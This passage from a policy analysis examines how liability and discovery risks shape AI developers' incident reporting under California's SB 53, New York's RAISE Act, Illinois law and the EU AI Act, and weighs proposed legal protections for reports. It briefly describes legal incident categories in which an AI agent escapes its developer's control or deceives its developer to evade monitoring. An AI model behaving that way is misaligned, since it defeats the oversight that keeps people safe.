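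Employees' statements can also hurt their employer in court. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Managers who see a colleague's warning in a complaint might discourage further warnings, even if they don't intend to hide an incident.

Some plaintiffs want to sue employees personally. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names Altman and "John Doe Employees 1-10" as defendants. Lawyers use "John Doe" for people whose names they don't yet know but may learn in discovery. An engineer could worry that putting her name on an internal report will make her one of those defendants. But the company would normally pay any damages, and proof that she reported the problem would probably help her more than hurt her, since she would have less evidence to show a jury if she had written nothing.

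Executives are more exposed. The Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which Florida law permits for officers who directed or knowingly allowed deceptive practices, according to theinnovationattorney. Because liability can depend on what an executive knew, executives have a reason to avoid receiving written warnings. A written warning also gives the employee who sent it some protection if her boss later claims that nobody told him.

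### Shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its serious risks in a registration statement. Under US securities law, buyers can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in that document without proving intent to deceive. Fear of such a suit encourages a developer to disclose more. The Next Web reported in June that OpenAI would have to describe the states' investigation of ChatGPT in its prospectus.

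Anthropic warned investors in an amended registration statement on 10 November that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted the warning as evidence in their complaint. The warning helped protect Anthropic from lawsuits by its shareholders, so omitting it to deny the nonprofits that evidence would have increased the risk from investors.

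General warnings of this kind also protect a company less once what they warn about has happened. Suppose a developer tells investors that it could lose control of an agent, when this has already happened 30 times. If the incidents come out and the share price falls, shareholders can argue that "could" misled them. If the developer had reported each incident promptly, the price might still have fallen, but shareholders would have had a weaker case.

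A stock market listing can also discourage reports. Executives whose pay depends on the share price may delay bad news, and a report that contradicts an earlier reassurance can itself lead to a suit. Private developers face some of these pressures too, since the Winters complaint also names ten unidentified investors as defendants. Investors who fear liability may ask harder questions about incidents or prefer not to know about them. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November 2026, which is too short a time to tell whether going public has made it more or less willing to report.

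## Legal protection in AI incident-reporting laws

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. All three keep the reports from the public, but none stops an injured person from using a report in court. The European Commission goes slightly further by telling developers that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a judge in a damages case may still read the report.

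| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Public access | Use in civil suits | Does filing count as an admission? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from records requests; anonymised summaries from 2027 | No restriction | Not stated |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt; anonymised summaries from 2028 | No restriction | Not stated |
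| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt; anonymised summaries from 2029 | No restriction | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from late 2027) | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office | Confidential | No restriction in the Act | Not stated |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable models | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Confidential | No restriction in the Act | No, according to the Commission |

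All three states also give a developer only 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### A report in California

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, such as when an AI agent running warehouse machinery escapes its developer's control and a forklift breaks a worker's leg. The others are tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

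Under SB 53, a developer's incident report must give the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The report is exempt from public-records requests, but a worker's lawyer can request the developer's copy in discovery. SB 53 has no clause on privilege, admissions or use in court, and it preserves all existing rights and remedies, so a court would probably treat the report like any other statement by the company.

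The most damaging part of the report is likely to be the explanation of why the incident qualifies, because the developer has to write that it lost control of its model and that somebody was hurt. But it doesn't have to explain why it lost control, so a cautious lawyer could keep the report to a few lines. Requiring so little detail reduces the developer's legal risk, but it also means that the state learns very little about the incident.

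The legislature said it made the reports confidential because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It did not present confidentiality as a way to encourage candour. Officials may still pass the reports to other state agencies, the legislature or the federal government.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. The verdict in the Tesla case described earlier was $243 million. A report that raised the chance of losing a case of that size by half a percentage point would cost the company about $1.2 million on average, more than the largest fine for not filing it. This comparison understates the risk of not reporting, because a jury that learns of an illegal cover-up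 may award punitive damages. Members of the public can also submit incident reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so the state may learn of an incident even if the developer doesn't report it. Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must report too, but the penalty section does not cover them.

SB 53 does more to address employees' fear of retaliation. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers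 and directors every quarter. Those briefings could later prove that the directors knew of a danger, so a rule that protects employees may also increase the company's fear of lawsuits.

### New York and Illinois

New York's 72-hour deadline starts once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois has much the same rule. A short deadline gets information to officials while they can still use it, but it also makes staff write before they have finished investigating. Both states let a developer amend its report later, but neither stops a plaintiff from showing a jury the first version, as the plaintiff wanted to do with the mistaken note about the wolf.

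The New York office must consider whether to pass reports to the state's attorney general. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation, so the injured worker could not claim damages just because the developer filed a report late. He could still sue over his leg injury under ordinary injury law.

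New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as the governor's attempt to "dampen the sting of liability." The clause probably helps developers very little, because defendants can normally make that argument anyway, and it does not keep an incident report from the jury.

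The Illinois attorney general receives every report directly and is the only official who can seek penalties for failing to report an incident. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and recommend improvements. Lawyers kept this kind of content out of reports on computer break-ins. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but the act does not list the risk of a lawsuit as a reason to redact. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, and the act does not stop a plaintiff from requesting it.

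### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first applies to companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* includes incident reporting among them. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Reports normally go to national authorities. If a developer builds a system on its own general-purpose model, reports will go to the AI Office instead (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

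The second duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk," the EU's term for risks that come with the most capable models. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act only says that developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay." Those that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept fixed deadlines:

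| If the model led to | The first report is due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when a developer only reasonably suspects that its model was involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall into the five-day category, though that attack did not meet California's threshold.

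The code also calls for much more information than California does, and this information could be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer as well as a regulator. A developer updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns, such as data on near misses.

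The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable because a template is not legislation, and a national court will decide for itself what a document proves. Even if filing a report admits nothing, the facts in it can still show that the company knew about a danger.

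### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make incident reports more useful to injured people. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

In most EU countries, plaintiffs cannot demand the other side's files as freely as they can in an American lawsuit. The directive narrows this difference by letting a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the plaintiff has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

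If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

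The directive makes it riskier for a developer to write a report, but also riskier to have no evidence to show the court. Suppose the warehouse accident happened in Lyon and the developer had sent the AI Office a root-cause analysis. The worker could ask the court to order its disclosure, and if the developer refused, the court would start by presuming a defect. A developer that had never investigated would have no analysis to disclose, but it would struggle to rebut a presumption based on complexity.

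Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for losses such as injury, damage to private property or the destruction of personal data, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of an intrusion.

### Four ways to protect a report

Lawmakers could borrow several protections from other fields, but each one deals with a different fear.

| Protection | Example | Fear it could reduce | What it leaves in place |
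| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-admission clause | The Commission's template | That reporting a suspicion concedes fault | Plaintiffs can still use the report to prove notice |
| Bar on using the report in court | Safety information that US hospitals share with Patient Safety Organizations | Lawsuits | Discipline at work and, usually, bad publicity |
| Immunity from penalties | The FAA's waiver for pilots | Punishment by a regulator | Lawsuits and employers |
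| Independent recipient | NASA's collection of pilots' reports | That the regulator will use the report against its author | Lawsuits, if the company keeps a copy |

A no-admission clause is the easiest protection to add because it deprives no one of evidence. It is most useful where companies must report suspected incidents, as under the EU code. But few experienced lawyers would change their advice because of it, since they worry mainly about what the report shows the company knew.

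A law can directly address the fear of lawsuits by barring the use of incident reports in court. Illinois's AI act has no such wording, although *IL SB0186*, an earlier Illinois General Assembly bill about health data, would have made that data neither admissible as evidence nor discoverable "in any action of any kind."

SB 53 fines large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. It does not fine a developer merely for having an incident, but an honest incident report could reveal such a failure. A promise not to fine a company for violations that it reports promptly would remove this risk, though it would not protect the company from a lawsuit by an injured worker.

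None of the AI laws provides for an independent body to receive reports. The AI Office supervises the developers whose reports it reads. The FAA was in a similar position when it ran its first programme for reporting any unsafe condition, and that programme received no reports. Developers might speak more freely to a body that could not punish them, particularly about near misses, where there is no injured person to demand the company's copy of the report. The state laws do not require reports of most near misses, because three of their four categories of reportable incident involve actual harm.

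These protections would not help an engineer who did not recognise an incident, had no time to write it up or correctly concluded that the law did not cover it. Those problems require training, simpler forms and broader definitions. Some employees may also fear retaliation from their managers. California, Illinois and the EU code address retaliation separately, but New York's AI act contains no whistleblower section.

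### What victims could lose

Legal protection for a report takes evidence away from the person who was hurt. This could matter more with AI than in medicine, because a patient can read her own chart, but a warehouse worker injured by an AI agent has no record of what the agent did or why. The logs belong to the developer or its customer, and the developer employs most of the people who can interpret them. The developer's report may be the only clear explanation of the accident. If courts exclude such reports, some valid claims will fail, and developers that expect to pay less in damages will have less reason to prevent accidents.

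Lawmakers can protect the report but not the facts in it, the same distinction the Supreme Court drew for conversations with lawyers in *Upjohn*. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 keeps a company's incident report out of court, along with any documents created solely to prepare it, but leaves all other records open to discovery. Under a similar rule for AI, the worker's lawyer could not get the report but could still demand the agent's logs, earlier test results and engineers' messages. The lawyer could also ask the engineers under oath when they first knew about the problem. Because the developer would still be liable for the same harm, much of the deterrent to reporting would remain.

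This reply works only if the underlying records survive. According to act legal, the Commission wants developers to track information continuously because evidence of what led to an incident is "often dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost." The EU code requires signatories to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. SB 53's only retention rule covers information that developers redact from published documents. If California protected reports without requiring developers to preserve their logs, the worker could lose access to both.

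Raw logs are also not a full substitute for an explanation. An expert might need months and access to the model to repeat the developer's root-cause analysis. One compromise is to protect only the first report, which staff write within days while they are still guessing, and leave the final analysis open to discovery. But lawyers would then have a strong reason to make the final analysis uninformative, as they did after the Capital One ruling. Protecting the analysis as well would probably produce better reports, but it would significantly disadvantage some victims.

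A legislature could reduce that drawback by making the protection conditional. Sawicki proposes that hospitals lose their privilege if they fail to report, and this rule would adapt easily to AI. A developer would lose the protection if it filed late, left out facts it knew or destroyed its logs.

### Proposals for AI safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. In AI policy, the term often refers to something other than protection for incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, sets out principles for regulating frontier models. It supports safe harbours for third-party evaluators, the outside researchers who test AI models. This could bring more incidents to light, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw would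 have less reason to fear legal action by the developer. It would not protect a developer that reports its own mistake. The report also supports a system for reporting harm from AI, but as a separate principle.

Another approach protects developers from the lawsuits themselves. The RISE Act, a bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming in 2025, would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models. A developer with this immunity would have less to fear from an incident report, but an injured patient would lose her claim against the developer. If the law protected only the report, she could still use other evidence to prove her case.

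In the debate over SB 53, most of the arguments about liability did not concern protecting reports. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying weakened it. Late amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. This limit may help a developer worried about lawsuits more than a legal privilege for its reports would, but it is worse for safety because the state learns nothing about incidents in those categories that cause no harm.

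Some supporters of SB 53 want the state to receive more information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report on which the law's approach is based. State attorneys general might resist a safe harbour that covered enforcement as well as private suits, because it would take away the kind of evidence they have been demanding from OpenAI.

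A single state could not protect developers very well. A developer may have to report a serious incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, in largely the same words. If California barred its report from court, a plaintiff could ask for the one sent to Illinois. Congress could solve this within the United States. All three state laws already let a developer meet the reporting duty through a federal rule, if the state has approved that rule as at least roughly as strict as its own. A federal rule that also protected reports could therefore replace the state filings, although New York would still require a copy.
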